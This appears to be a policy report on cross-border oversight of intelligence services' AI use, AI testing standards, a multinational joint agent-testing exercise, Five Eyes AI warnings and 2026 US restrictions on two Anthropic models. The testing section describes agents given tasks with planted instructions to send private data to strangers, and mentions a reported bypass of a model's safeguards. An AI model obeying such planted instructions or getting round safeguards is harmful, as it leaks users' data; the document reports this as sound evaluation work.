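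Five European intelligence oversight bodies argued in 2018 that divided oversight need not leave a gap if it is thorough on both sides of the border. Their argument may hold for a written report, which each side can judge for itself, but it is weaker for an AI-generated lead, because whether the lead justifies surveillance depends on facts that the two states hold separately.

Oversight is also not always thorough on both sides. Some oversight bodies may review data exchanges only when the data concern their own nationals or residents. Most people in A's records are probably neither nationals nor residents of B, so B's overseer might have no power to examine how the model processed those records.

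Secrecy between overseers makes this worse. During their joint project, the five European bodies often could not discuss matters they all already knew about, such as the contents of agreements between their services. Some information was public in one country but confidential in another. Services also exchange data by phone and at meetings, and these exchanges are hard to review afterwards.

### When an overseer counts as a third party

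A's overseer may not even see the names that B sent, because many services apply the third party rule to their own oversight bodies. The argument for this is that B entrusted the names to A alone and cannot judge whether a foreign committee will keep them secret. If A shows them to the committee, B may send less next time.

Some countries do not regard their oversight bodies as third parties. *Oversight of international intelligence cooperation* (2017) names Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden. The EU's fundamental rights agency attributes this to a kind of bargain in which overseers accept that terrorism obliges services to exchange information regularly, and in return get full access to that information. The Belgian body, for example, gave a favourable opinion on exchanging data about foreign fighters but insisted on keeping real control over such work.

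The agency expects this access to improve cooperation between services, because foreign partners value information from a service under proper oversight. This effect has not been measured, but the Dutch services' growing exchange with northern European partners is consistent with it.

Full access would let A's overseer read the 518 names, but not inspect B's model or discuss the case with B's overseer. Overseers can also be denied access within their own country. In 2023, Britain's foreign secretary refused to give the Investigatory Powers Commissioner certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority. The commissioner challenged the decision and obtained the documents in September 2024, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025).

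### The Five Eyes oversight council

The Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council has seven member bodies, none of which is a parliamentary committee. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have one each. Canada and New Zealand have two each, one that reviews the services' work and one that approves certain operations in advance.

For most of the council's existence, its members have used it to compare methods. At their November 2024 meeting in Australia, they asked whether it should also act collectively. They judged joint inspections "currently infeasible", according to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *2024 Annual Meeting of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council*. But they agreed to support coordinated inspections with shared outcomes, and to show each other their annual inspection plans where possible. Most also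 wanted each body to stay independent within its own country, which they thought meant coordinating rather than acting jointly.

In the port example, if the two overseers only exchanged practice, B's overseer might teach A's how to measure a model's errors. In a coordinated inspection, each would examine its own service's part in the smuggling project and then tell the other what it concluded. In a joint inspection, officials from both countries would read the same files. Exchanging methods would not reveal the 500 people, but either kind of inspection could, as long as the conclusions the overseers shared included B's error rate.

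The 2024 meeting also created six networks that work between the annual sessions. They cover law, technology, staffing, inspections, transparency and "contested environments", meaning oversight during a crisis or conflict. The legal network reviewed the council's charter, and members agreed on a revised version in London in October 2025. The new charter replaced a permanent secretariat run by the American member with a rotating one.

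The London meeting ran from 13 to 17 October and opened with the heads of MI5, GCHQ and Britain's Secret Intelligence Service. FIORC devoted one session to AI, in which the British, Australian, New Zealand and Canadian bodies described their work so far. IPCO's panel of outside technical experts then led a discussion of large language models and of when developing an AI system is proportionate. Members also compared how they check a service's decision to keep a software flaw secret instead of reporting it, a task that will matter more as AI finds more flaws.

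The decisions on AI were modest. Members committed to keep evaluating and sharing good practice in AI oversight, and gave each network specific tasks, which the published summary does not list. The summary mentions no joint review of an AI system or common test for one.

The next meeting was due in Wellington in December 2026, and IGIS New Zealand's *Who we cooperate with* confirms that the country's inspector-general is the host. No account of the meeting was public in early December. NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action on AI* shows that the five countries' cyber agencies issued a June 2026 warning about AI and cyber security, which some outlets wrongly credited to the council.

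### The European group

The project that the Belgian, Danish, Dutch, Norwegian and Swiss bodies described in 2018 led to a permanent group. The British body joined in 2019, and that December the six signed a charter as the Intelligence Oversight Working Group. Two Swedish bodies followed in October 2022, according to CTIVD's *International cooperation between oversight bodies*. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) had also joined by November 2025, when the Intelligence Oversight Working Group (2025) adopted a new charter. The group now has nine members from eight countries.

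The British and Canadian bodies belong to both groups. The Five Eyes and the five original European countries form 45 pairs, of which 30 are in regular contact, a density of 0.67. Without the British and Canadian bodies' European ties, 20 pairs would be in regular contact, a density of 0.44.

The group's main achievement is still the original project, in which the five bodies also learned about each other's legal systems and agreed on the obstacles they faced. The new charter provides for more such projects. Staff meet twice a year and can draft a proposal with goals, methods and a timetable. The heads of the bodies decide on it at their annual meeting. A project on AI leads could follow this procedure, but none is publicly known.

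The group has had less success in removing the obstacles it identified. None of the five founding bodies had an explicit legal basis for exchanging data with another overseer, and in 2018 they asked legislators to relax the secrecy rules between them. They wanted to discuss first their services' agreements, and then any information the services had already given each other. The 2025 charter is not legally binding and still limits sharing to what national law allows.

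Under the European charter, what overseers may share can also depend on agreements between the services they oversee. FIORC's original charter included a similar clause. Two services could therefore use their own agreement to restrict what their overseers tell each other. Parliaments could prevent this by giving overseers a statutory right to share findings, at least with bodies that meet the same security standards.

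### What overseers report about their own powers

In September 2017, Privacy International and partner organisations wrote to oversight bodies in more than 40 countries about intelligence sharing. Bodies in 20 countries replied, assessing their own laws, mandates and powers, and some doubted that their mandate allowed them to monitor sharing effectively. Fewer than half the countries replied, and weak or secretive bodies are probably less likely to answer a campaign group, so the replies may well make oversight look better than it is. They also describe the bodies' legal powers rather than how often the bodies used them.

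For the more recent *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), the European think tank interface surveyed overseers from eleven democracies about practices involving personal data that services buy from companies. Ten delegations answered in writing, and twelve bodies attended a workshop at the Council of Europe in May 2025.

The survey was about purchased data rather than AI, but the two overlap. A British review quoted by interface describes commercially curated data as among the best material for training services' models. Some companies also keep the data on their own servers and let a service search it there. If B used such a system in the port example, a company would hold some of the evidence about the 518 names, and both overseers might be unable to question that company. Only one body at the workshop appeared to have the power to make private firms assist its investigations.

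Eight of the ten oversight delegations had investigated policies or laws on acquiring commercial data. All but one delegation learned of new contracts only after the service had concluded them, if at all, and none could block a contract. Most had a mandate to inspect data sharing with domestic and foreign partners, but none reported inspecting or auditing transfers that involved purchased data.

The sample is small, and interface did not identify who gave which answer, so outsiders cannot check the replies against national law. Half the delegations answered that some purchases needed prior authorisation, but in a show of hands at the workshop, only two countries indicated that an independent body was involved. The others had apparently counted approval by a minister or by the service itself. The workshop corrected this mistake, but other written answers could contain similar ones. The sample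 also includes some of the most extensive oversight systems in the world, so the situation elsewhere is probably worse.

One delegate reported that their institution could follow almost any lead without having to justify its interest, except in certain cases of cooperation with foreign partners.

### National reviews of AI

Four of the Five Eyes countries' oversight bodies have examined AI or begun to do so.

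| Country | What the overseer examines | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Six agencies' use of AI | Written questions and follow-up, January to April 2024 | No legal concerns; three recommendations |
| United Kingdom | AI in the use of surveillance powers | Questions during regular inspections | Scope and method published |
| New Zealand | Two services' use of AI | Classified review | Public summary, June 2026 |
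| Canada | AI in national security and intelligence | Not yet published | In progress in December 2025 |

Jessup's *Preliminary Inquiry* (2024) in Australia concluded that a fuller investigation was unnecessary. It relied on the agencies' answers and describes no test of an AI system, so its reassurance is mostly about policies and intentions. A few agencies wanted to explore more autonomous systems. Jessup recommended that agencies keep improving their approval processes and make AI systems easier to audit. The third recommendation, to work with policymakers so that general AI rules would not rule out intelligence work, suggests that an overseer may also worry about too much regulation.

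New Zealand's review looked more closely at how the services assess, approve and deploy their tools. Horsley (2026) found in *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* that neither service let AI make decisions or relied on its outputs to make them. But guidance was scattered across their document systems, and some records did not describe the risks well. Horsley wants each tool to have one current source of information that is easy to find. Without one, an overseer could struggle to tell which version of a model produced a lead.

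Horsley also points out that New Zealand law does not mention AI. A service needs a warrant for covert surveillance in a private place, but the warrant authorises the intrusion, not the use of AI to assist it. In the port example, if A worked under a similar law, it could obtain valid warrants for all 518 people even if no one in its country had assessed B's model.

The British body's questions suit such a case. IPCO (2025) asks whether AI increases the number of people that authorities can investigate, and how it changes the intrusion on targets and bystanders. Its technical panel has also published a framework for judging whether an AI model is proportionate. IPCO says the framework covers everything from the first concept to the use of results.

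Resources may limit how often inspectors can ask these questions. IPCO oversees about 600 public authorities and carried out 393 inspections in 2024. Its budget for 2025/26 is £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before, and IPCO warned that further cuts could make inspections less frequent or less thorough. Australia's inspector-general does not yet use AI in oversight work, though the office began exploring possible uses in 2026 (IGIS Australia's *IGIS Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) transparency statement* (2026)).

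Canada's review has the broadest title. NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025) still listed it as in progress in December 2025. NSIRA belongs to both international groups, so it is well placed to ask about foreign partners.

The published Australian and New Zealand findings include no case of data being traced to a foreign partner and back. The overseers also did not design their reviews to fit together. Australia's inquiry ended before Britain had set its questions, so the two countries' answers are hard to compare. If the four bodies agreed on even a few common questions, such as how many people a system screens and how often it is wrong, their next national reviews could serve as a parallel investigation.

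### Ways to join the two halves

Services have said little publicly about the remedies that overseers and researchers propose, so this table lists the objections they would likely raise, given the third party rule and ordinary caution.

| Remedy | What it could reveal in the port example | Likely objection from services | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reviews | Faults within A or within B | Extra work, possible leaks | European bodies have done one |
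| Shared findings | B's error rate, if B's overseer may disclose it | Findings could expose methods | Five Eyes bodies support it in principle |
| Cleared joint team | The whole chain | Foreign officials would see tools and sources | Five Eyes bodies judged joint inspections infeasible in 2024 |
| Common log | The error rate and what A did with the names | Logs show what a service is looking for | No known example |

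Parallel reviews are the easiest to arrange because overseers don't have to share secrets across borders. But as the port example shows, two overseers could each review carefully and still miss the 500 people. Parallel reviews would work better for AI if the overseers first agreed to publish a few figures that are safe to disclose.

Letting overseers share their findings would do more. The European bodies' 2018 proposal rests on the sensible point that hiding information from overseers protects very little once two services have exchanged it. However, B never gave A its model's error rate, the one number A's overseer needs, so a right to discuss only what the services had exchanged would not cover it. The overseers would also have to be free to share their own conclusions.

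Services could object that B's staff may tell their own overseer less about their model's faults if they expect criticism of it to reach a partner. Limiting what overseers share to a short list of facts would reduce this risk but not remove it.

A joint team could follow the whole chain from the phone records to the surveillance. Each inspector would need legal powers in the other country and permission to see the other service's information, as well as security clearance. B might reasonably refuse to show A's inspectors a model it had not shared with A. Clearance is probably a smaller obstacle within the Five Eyes, since the council's original charter already required delegates to hold it.

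Secondments are a smaller step. IPCO has already lent staff to NSIRA for a short period. At the 2024 meeting, the Australian, Canadian and New Zealand members were open to more secondments, while the British and American members expected to need another one to two years. A seconded inspector learns how the host works but doesn't gain a right to share the host's secret information with their home organisation.

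With a common log, both services would record the same reference number, purpose and limits on use when A sent the phone records. B would add its model's version and measured error rate, and A would add what it did with the names. The overseers could then compare entries without exchanging the records. Interface already recommends that overseers get comprehensive logs of how services use purchased data. Logs also suit the volume of modern exchanges, since the European bodies found that checking every transfer separately was no longer feasible.

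A common log raises serious practical problems. A log of searches can reveal a service's targets, so a spy would want to steal it. Some services may also lack the systems to keep one. IPCO has repeatedly criticised the outdated technology that British authorities use to manage intercepted material. An error rate that B measured on its own data may not hold for travellers at a port in A's country, so A would need to test the model on a sample of its own records.

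Two friendly services could start with something simpler than a full log. B could attach the model's measured error rate to every batch of AI-generated leads, along with the data it used to measure that rate. This would reveal far less than sharing the model and would require no contact between the overseers. A's analysts could then do the calculation before putting anyone under surveillance. A's overseer could check that they had done it, provided A's country did not treat the overseer as a third party.

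## Agreeing on tests and technical standards for AI

An error rate attached to a batch of leads helps the receiving service only if both services measure errors the same way. Suppose that in the port example B counts a lead as false only when the police clear the person, while A also counts anyone whom prosecutors have not charged after a year. The same model might then have a false-alarm rate of 1% by B's method and 3% by A's, or about 500 versus 1,500 wrongly flagged people out of 50,000. A technical standard, meaning a written method or format that several organisations agree to use, could remove this ambiguity without a treaty.

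### What a standard could do for intelligence work

The most valuable standard would let one state rely on another's test. The testing state would share a record of the test instead of the model. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's AI institute, recommends that such a record include the purpose of the test, the method, the exact version and settings of the model, the uncertainty in the results and any conflict of interest. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. The state receiving the record would still need to run some check on its own records.

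A standard could also turn release limits into labels that software can read. If the five services in the hypothetical pool kept their intercepts in a labelled database, the labels would protect E's messages only if all five services wrote and read labels in the same way and used systems built to obey them. NATO has already standardised part of this. Its standard 4774 defines a common format for labels that show a document's classification and who may receive it, and standard 4778 defines how to attach the label to the data.

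Overseers would benefit most from a common standard for logs, because two overseers can compare logs only if the services they oversee record the same events in the same fields. A draft standard from ISO/IEC, the joint programme of two international standards organisations, sets out common requirements and an information model for recording events in AI systems. Services would probably have to add their own fields for partners' restrictions.

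### The bodies and their reach

Governments do much of their cross-border AI testing through a network of government institutes that test advanced models. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. New Zealand is the only Five Eyes country that is not a member.

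The network completed its first guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance covers automated tests, in which software, often another AI model, grades a model's answers. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results. It is written for outside evaluators who advise businesses and governments, though an intelligence service could also follow it. Services that plan to use agents, as GCHQ does for cyber defence, will need the guidance on agents that the network intends to work on next.

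The AI committee of ISO and IEC, known as SC 42, has a much wider membership. Its standard on managing AI, adopted in Europe in 2026, is open to any organisation that uses AI, whatever its size or type, according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2026). That includes intelligence services, but the standard covers how an organisation manages AI, not how well a particular model translates or identifies suspects. ISO lists the OECD, UNESCO and a consumer federation among the committee's partner organisations, but not NATO or any defence or intelligence body. Defence officials may still sit in national delegations.

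CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, write standards that help firms comply with the AI Act. One draft, EN 18229-1, covers logging and refers readers to the ISO/IEC draft for further guidance, according to VDE, a German electrotechnical association. Because these standards are written to support the Act, its national-security exclusion also limits where they apply.

NATO's standards come closest to intelligence work because they cover the exchange of military intelligence, but each ally decides whether to adopt them. In 2023 the alliance began work on a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO's work mostly doesn't cover civilian services such as MI5.

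| Body | Does it cover intelligence uses? | Does China take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | Services may use its guidance; no known joint test of an intelligence task | No |
| ISO/IEC AI committee | Any organisation may use its management standard | Yes |
| CEN and CENELEC | Not where the AI Act exempts national security | Not directly |
| NATO | Military intelligence, if allies adopt the standard | No |

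China is a full participant in ISO/IEC work. In 2024, a Chinese expert led one of SC 42's five working groups, according to SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). The parent committee's published list shows that its participating members included China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States when it met in São Paulo in May 2026. China's own committee, which mirrors SC 42, drew more than 400 people to a meeting in December 2025, according to SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standards. European bodies also adopt ISO/IEC texts, so Chinese experts can influence European standards indirectly.

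Outside ISO/IEC, AI testing is dividing into camps. Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) reports that China has begun to build a state-led safety benchmark that covers problems such as data leaks. ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reports that the World AI Cooperation Organisation grew from 29 signatories to 38 in its first month, while Washington was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a similar split at that summer's meetings. If countries do choose, each camp may give little weight to the other's test results.

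### A joint test in nine languages

The network's third joint exercise shows how much work a common test takes. The network published results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Nine of the ten members took part. The United States was not listed as a participant, although part of the exercise used American test code.

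The institutes tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as file search or email. Singapore led one set of tests, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Each agent received 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction to send private data to a stranger. A third group consisted of ordinary requests that were risky or vague, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. The tools were simulated, so no agent could do real damage.

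Two other models judged the agents' actions, and then people who knew each language did the same. The report describes the four models only by size and whether the developer has released the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

| Model | Role | Result, by language |
|---|---|---|
| A: larger, closed weights | Agent | Behaved safely in about 33–57% of tasks |
| B: smaller, open weights | Agent | Behaved safely in about 14–35% of tasks |
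| C: large, closed weights | Judge | Disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks |
| D: smaller, open weights | Judge | Disagreed with people on 23–41% of tasks |

No language was consistently safer. Model A passed 57% of tasks in English and 47% in Farsi, while Model B did better in French than in English. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, because each agent attempted each task only once and a pass rate near 50% on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

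Planted instructions worked less often in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team found that the agents often failed to operate the tools in Farsi and so left harmful tasks half finished. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. An intelligence service that relied on the pass rate alone could mistake this failure to use the tools for safety, and might be unprepared if the next version of the model is less safe.

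The institutes disagreed about what counted as safe, such as whether it was harmful to send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Some annotators forced every case into pass or fail, while others marked hard cases as impossible to assess. People gave a failing grade to an agent that began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, but some AI judges passed it because it had not finished. The AI judges were usually more lenient than people, except in Mandarin, where they were stricter. The French institute objected that the instructions required the judges to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew, and it tried a simpler version. Translation could also make a tool fail if a name was changed in the task but not in the matching tool.

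Britain led the other strand, on hacking. Institutes from Britain, the EU and Australia tested two openly released models, E and F, on 40 professional-level security puzzles and 79 easier ones. Each model had ten attempts at each puzzle. Changing the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text the models could process brought almost no extra successes. Faults in the test environment mattered more, and may have made the models look weaker than they were. A keyword search found signs of faults in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's, and a misnamed file spoiled four of ten attempts at one puzzle.

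The report also contradicts itself. Its statistical analysis found that Model E got worse as testers raised the setting that controls randomness, but its key findings attribute the decline to Model F. A partner who read only the key findings would adjust the wrong model.

The models tested dated from mid-2025, so the pass rates are a poor guide to how current models would do. The institutes mainly wanted to improve their methods, and the exercise succeeded in that. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) have since jointly tested how agents leak data in ordinary use, without an attacker. But in none of this work did one state accept another's result in place of its own test.

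### Britain's partnerships with Canada and Norway

Two British announcements from late 2026 bring AI institutes closer to security agencies. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), dated 13 October, renews a 2024 agreement between the two countries' institutes. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 12 November, starts a new area of cooperation with a country outside the network.

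| | UK and Canada | UK and Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Firmest promises | Work on compatible security standards; regular exchanges on frontier models and test methods; better information sharing, including through Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports | Ministers to stay in regular contact |
| Only to explore | Staff exchanges and coordinated tests | Sharing test practice between AI bodies, with the national cyber agencies involved; joint development and testing of defence AI |
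| Already done | Partnership since 2024; joint Five Eyes cyber warning in June 2026 | Statement signed |

Neither announcement reports a completed joint test. The British and Canadian institutes both took part in the network's 2025 exercise, so the two countries have some shared experience. The Norwegian text creates no legal obligations and makes all cooperation subject to available resources.

The mention of Five Eyes channels is the most significant detail for intelligence work. It suggests that the two governments expect some findings about AI to be too sensitive to share with the whole network, where six of the ten members are outside the Five Eyes.

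### What "open" means

Definitions can be easier to agree on than tests. On 29 May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026), a group of seven large advanced economies, published a non-binding vocabulary for AI models that developers call "open". All four of its levels include free access to the weights and to the code needed to run the model.

| Term | What else the developer releases | Licence |
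|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Training code and all training data | Open source |
| Open Source AI | Training code, and a description of any data it cannot share | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Nothing further required | Open source |
| Weights Available AI | Nothing further required | May restrict commercial use, places or purposes |

A service can run a partner's model on its own computers at any of the four levels, but a "weights available" licence might forbid intelligence work or use in the service's country. Only the top level would let the service search all the training data for material that an adversary had planted.

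The G7 agreed on little beyond the labels. The ministers acknowledged that the meaning of "open" remains contested, and they only encouraged developers to state which parts they release. They set no rule on which models are too dangerous to release. Agreement on the labels was probably possible because it required no government to give anything up. Intelligence services could start the same way, by agreeing on what "false lead", "human review" and "AI-generated" mean in the reports they already exchange.

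### Why common tests fall short

The best test data is often secret. Suppose Norway wants to know whether a British model can transcribe Russian military radio. The obvious test is a set of real intercepts with correct transcripts, but giving them to Britain would reveal which channels Norway can hear. ISED suggests that evaluators with dangerous test data share a description of how they built it, along with artificial examples. This works for questions about biological weapons, where the content is dangerous, but less well for intercepts, whose existence may itself be secret. Norway could run the test itself and report only the score, but then Britain would have to hand over the model.

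Scores can be sensitive too. If a service published how accurately its model transcribes a dialect, speakers of that dialect would know how careful to be on the phone. ISED proposes giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to developers. Intelligence services could share scores in the same way, but results that only a few governments may see cannot become a general standard.

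Standards also take longer to write than developers take to replace their models. ISO/IEC registered its logging project in March 2024. Members voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, 2026). *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the text had reached the final draft stage by June 2026 but was still unfinished. Developers released several generations of models in that time. Delay matters less for log and label formats, which need not change with every model, than for tests of what models can do. Services would therefore do better to standardise the formats first and update the tests among themselves.

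Adoption is voluntary almost everywhere. NIST, the US standards agency, says the American draft on which the network built its guidance is for "voluntary adoption". Governments also bring their own aims to the work. NIST (2026) announced that the American institute would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network as well as for sound measurement. Even without a universal rule, a service could refuse to act on a partner's AI-generated leads unless they came with a test record in the agreed format, much as a company can require its suppliers to meet a standard.

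### Institutes close to security agencies

An AI institute that works with intelligence services can run tests that others cannot. Staff with security clearance can use classified data and learn which attacks adversaries are attempting. Developers may also tell the institute more about their models' weaknesses, because it can keep the details secret. Under the Norwegian statement, the British institute would share practice on cyber security through the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ.

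More access does not guarantee better evidence, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) cautions about outside evaluators of AI companies. Classified results are also harder to check. The errors in the network's 2025 exercise came to light in a published report, which named two different models for the same decline. Far fewer readers could have noticed that discrepancy if the report had been secret.

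Close ties to intelligence services could also make foreigners trust an institute less. Knowing about a flaw in a model's safeguards helps the people who repair it, but it also helps a service that breaks into foreign networks. A developer in Kenya or Japan might therefore hesitate to reveal a flaw to an institute that reports through Five Eyes channels. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking ability of American models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Other states may suspect that flaws found in this testing will also reach intelligence services.

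Little public evidence shows how large either effect is. The benefit probably outweighs the harm for tests of hacking ability, where intelligence services know things that outsiders cannot. Secrecy adds much less to tests of translation or data leaks, because public benchmarks already provide a good deal of information. An institute could limit the harm by publishing its methods, keeping only test data and sensitive scores secret, and stating in writing which findings it may pass to an intelligence service. Neither the Canadian nor the Norwegian announcement contains such a rule.

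## Warning partners about AI threats and giving them access to models

An AI institute or intelligence service that discovers a dangerous flaw has to decide which foreign governments to tell, how much to tell them, and when. Governments also have to decide whether to give partners access to the AI models that find such flaws, which partners could use to check their own systems. The United States faced both decisions in 2026.

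### From a secret finding to a warning

Suppose Canada's signals-intelligence service reads a criminal group's messages and learns that the group is using a commercial AI model to find flaws in the software that runs water-treatment plants. The service has to take several steps before a plant in New Zealand is safer.

The service's analysts first assess the finding, because the criminals may be boasting. They could give the same model the same software and see whether it finds a flaw. If it does, the service can also tell the software's maker about the flaw without revealing that it reads the group's messages, because anyone with the model could have found it.

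The service then removes whatever would expose its source, such as the group's name and the dates of the messages. It may also have to omit the fact that criminals already know about the flaw, which is the detail most likely to make a plant operator fix it quickly.

For other countries to sign the warning, their agencies must agree on the wording. One agency may object to naming the model's developer, and another to stating how confident the analysts are. A joint warning carries more authority than a national one, but it often contains less information because of such objections.

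The software's maker should usually hear about a flaw first, so that a fix exists by the time attackers read about it. Partner governments and plant operators come next, and the public last. The operators then have to install the fix, but the Canadian service has no authority over a plant in New Zealand and may never learn whether the plant's staff installed it.

### The disclosure dilemma

A state may hold intelligence that would help others enforce a rule, but revealing it could show how the state obtained it. Firms have a similar problem when their evidence of unfair trade includes prices or costs that competitors could exploit. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this the disclosure dilemma. It leads states and firms to keep quiet even when they want the rule to work.

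Their remedy is an international organisation that can receive such information, protect it and act on it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, used more intelligence from its members after the 1991 Gulf War exposed an Iraqi weapons programme that its inspectors had missed. A member can now point inspectors to a suspicious site without publishing its evidence. This also gives states with good intelligence more influence over where inspectors look.

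This remedy suits AI warnings less well because thousands of plant operators have to act on a flaw in their software, and they need to know which software is affected, whereas a handful of inspectors can act on a secret about a nuclear site. The dilemma is milder when the right response doesn't depend on the secret. A government can tell operators to install every update within a day without explaining why, although many will ignore an unexplained instruction.

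### The Five Eyes statement of June 2026

On 22 June 2026 the heads of six cyber agencies published a joint warning about AI. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom each had one signatory, and the United States had two, from the NSA and from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian systems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift* lists each signatory's parent organisation. All the agencies except CISA are part of signals-intelligence services, so most of the signatories probably had access to secret evidence.

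The agencies expected frontier models to exceed what industry anticipated and to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They advised company leaders to:

- expose fewer systems to the internet
- install security updates faster
- deal with software that its maker no longer supports
- limit who can reach critical systems
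- rehearse for a breach

The agencies also urged firms to use AI to defend themselves. They said the five measures were not new, only more urgent.

The statement names no model, attacker or incident, and gives no evidence for its forecast of months. It also omits what governments themselves would do, an objection the Financial Times raised at the time (quoted in Berger, 2026, *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*). A board could follow the advice but not use it to decide which systems to repair first.

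Secrecy cannot explain all of this vagueness, because some good evidence was already public. In March, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reported how well the best public models carried out a simulated attack on a company network. Over eighteen months, the models had gone from almost no progress to completing more than half of the steps, for about £65 per attempt, according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). The agencies may have left these figures out to keep the text short for company boards, or because six signatories found it easier to agree on general advice.

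### What allies lost when two models disappeared

On 12 June, ten days before the agencies told firms to defend themselves with AI, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter restricting two of the most capable models for that work, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed letter", which imposes a licence requirement on a particular company. The government therefore did not have to publish a general rule first, which would have given allies a chance to comment.

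HSF Kramer (2026) explains that Anthropic could not restrict Fable to Americans, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5.21 pm and gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor flaws that were already known, and it found that other public models could detect them too. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger, but it said officials had given it their evidence only verbally.

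The order cut off foreign governments and firms, and it also covered cyber defenders from partner countries. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). SC Media UK reports that the legal-AI start-up Legion went to court on 23 June because its developers in Canada had been cut off.

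No public record shows that Washington gave any allied government advance notice or an explanation, though it could have given either through secret channels. University of Surrey researchers describe users in allied countries as losing access without warning. Britain might also have been able to help. Its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so it held evidence on the question that worried the Americans, but no public record shows that they asked for it.

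Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Reddie (2026) notes that the exemption also covered these organisations' foreign employees, but according to Chatham House the organisations were all American. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July. Mythos took longer to reach foreign users, and Anthropic was then still coordinating with the government on extending it to international partners.

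A second order could harm allies more than the first. HSF Kramer found that Anthropic had since changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' nationality. If the company can now tell foreigners from Americans, it could comply with a similar order by cutting off only foreigners. American customers would then have little reason to press for a quick reversal.

Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey recommend that Britain negotiate guaranteed access to frontier AI with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. They also want the models to run on computers in Britain where possible. Openly released models are only a partial fallback, because many of the best are Chinese and Washington might ask allies to avoid them. Woodward and Rogoyski warn the United States that unexplained restrictions push allies to build their own systems, much as fear of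 losing the American GPS signal led Europe to fund Galileo.

A guarantee between governments would be hard to enforce, as Ukraine found when the United States stopped sharing intelligence with it. But the June exemption suggests that a modest version is possible. If the Commerce Department could draw up a list of trusted organisations within two weeks, it could keep one ready that includes the cyber agencies and AI institutes of close allies. Those bodies could then still test the model and advise on the danger after an emergency order.

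### What ministers promised in Sydney

The five countries' home affairs, interior and security ministers met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026. Their communiqué, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), treats access to models quite differently from scrutiny of them.

On access, the ministers "committed to deepen collaboration with industry", which includes "enabling timely access to frontier models". They did not define "timely", name any models or state who would get access, which could be governments, companies that run power grids, or both. They committed to working with industry, but not to keeping models available to one another. The Commerce Department, rather than the ministers who signed, is responsible for American export controls. The communiqué does not mention the events of June.

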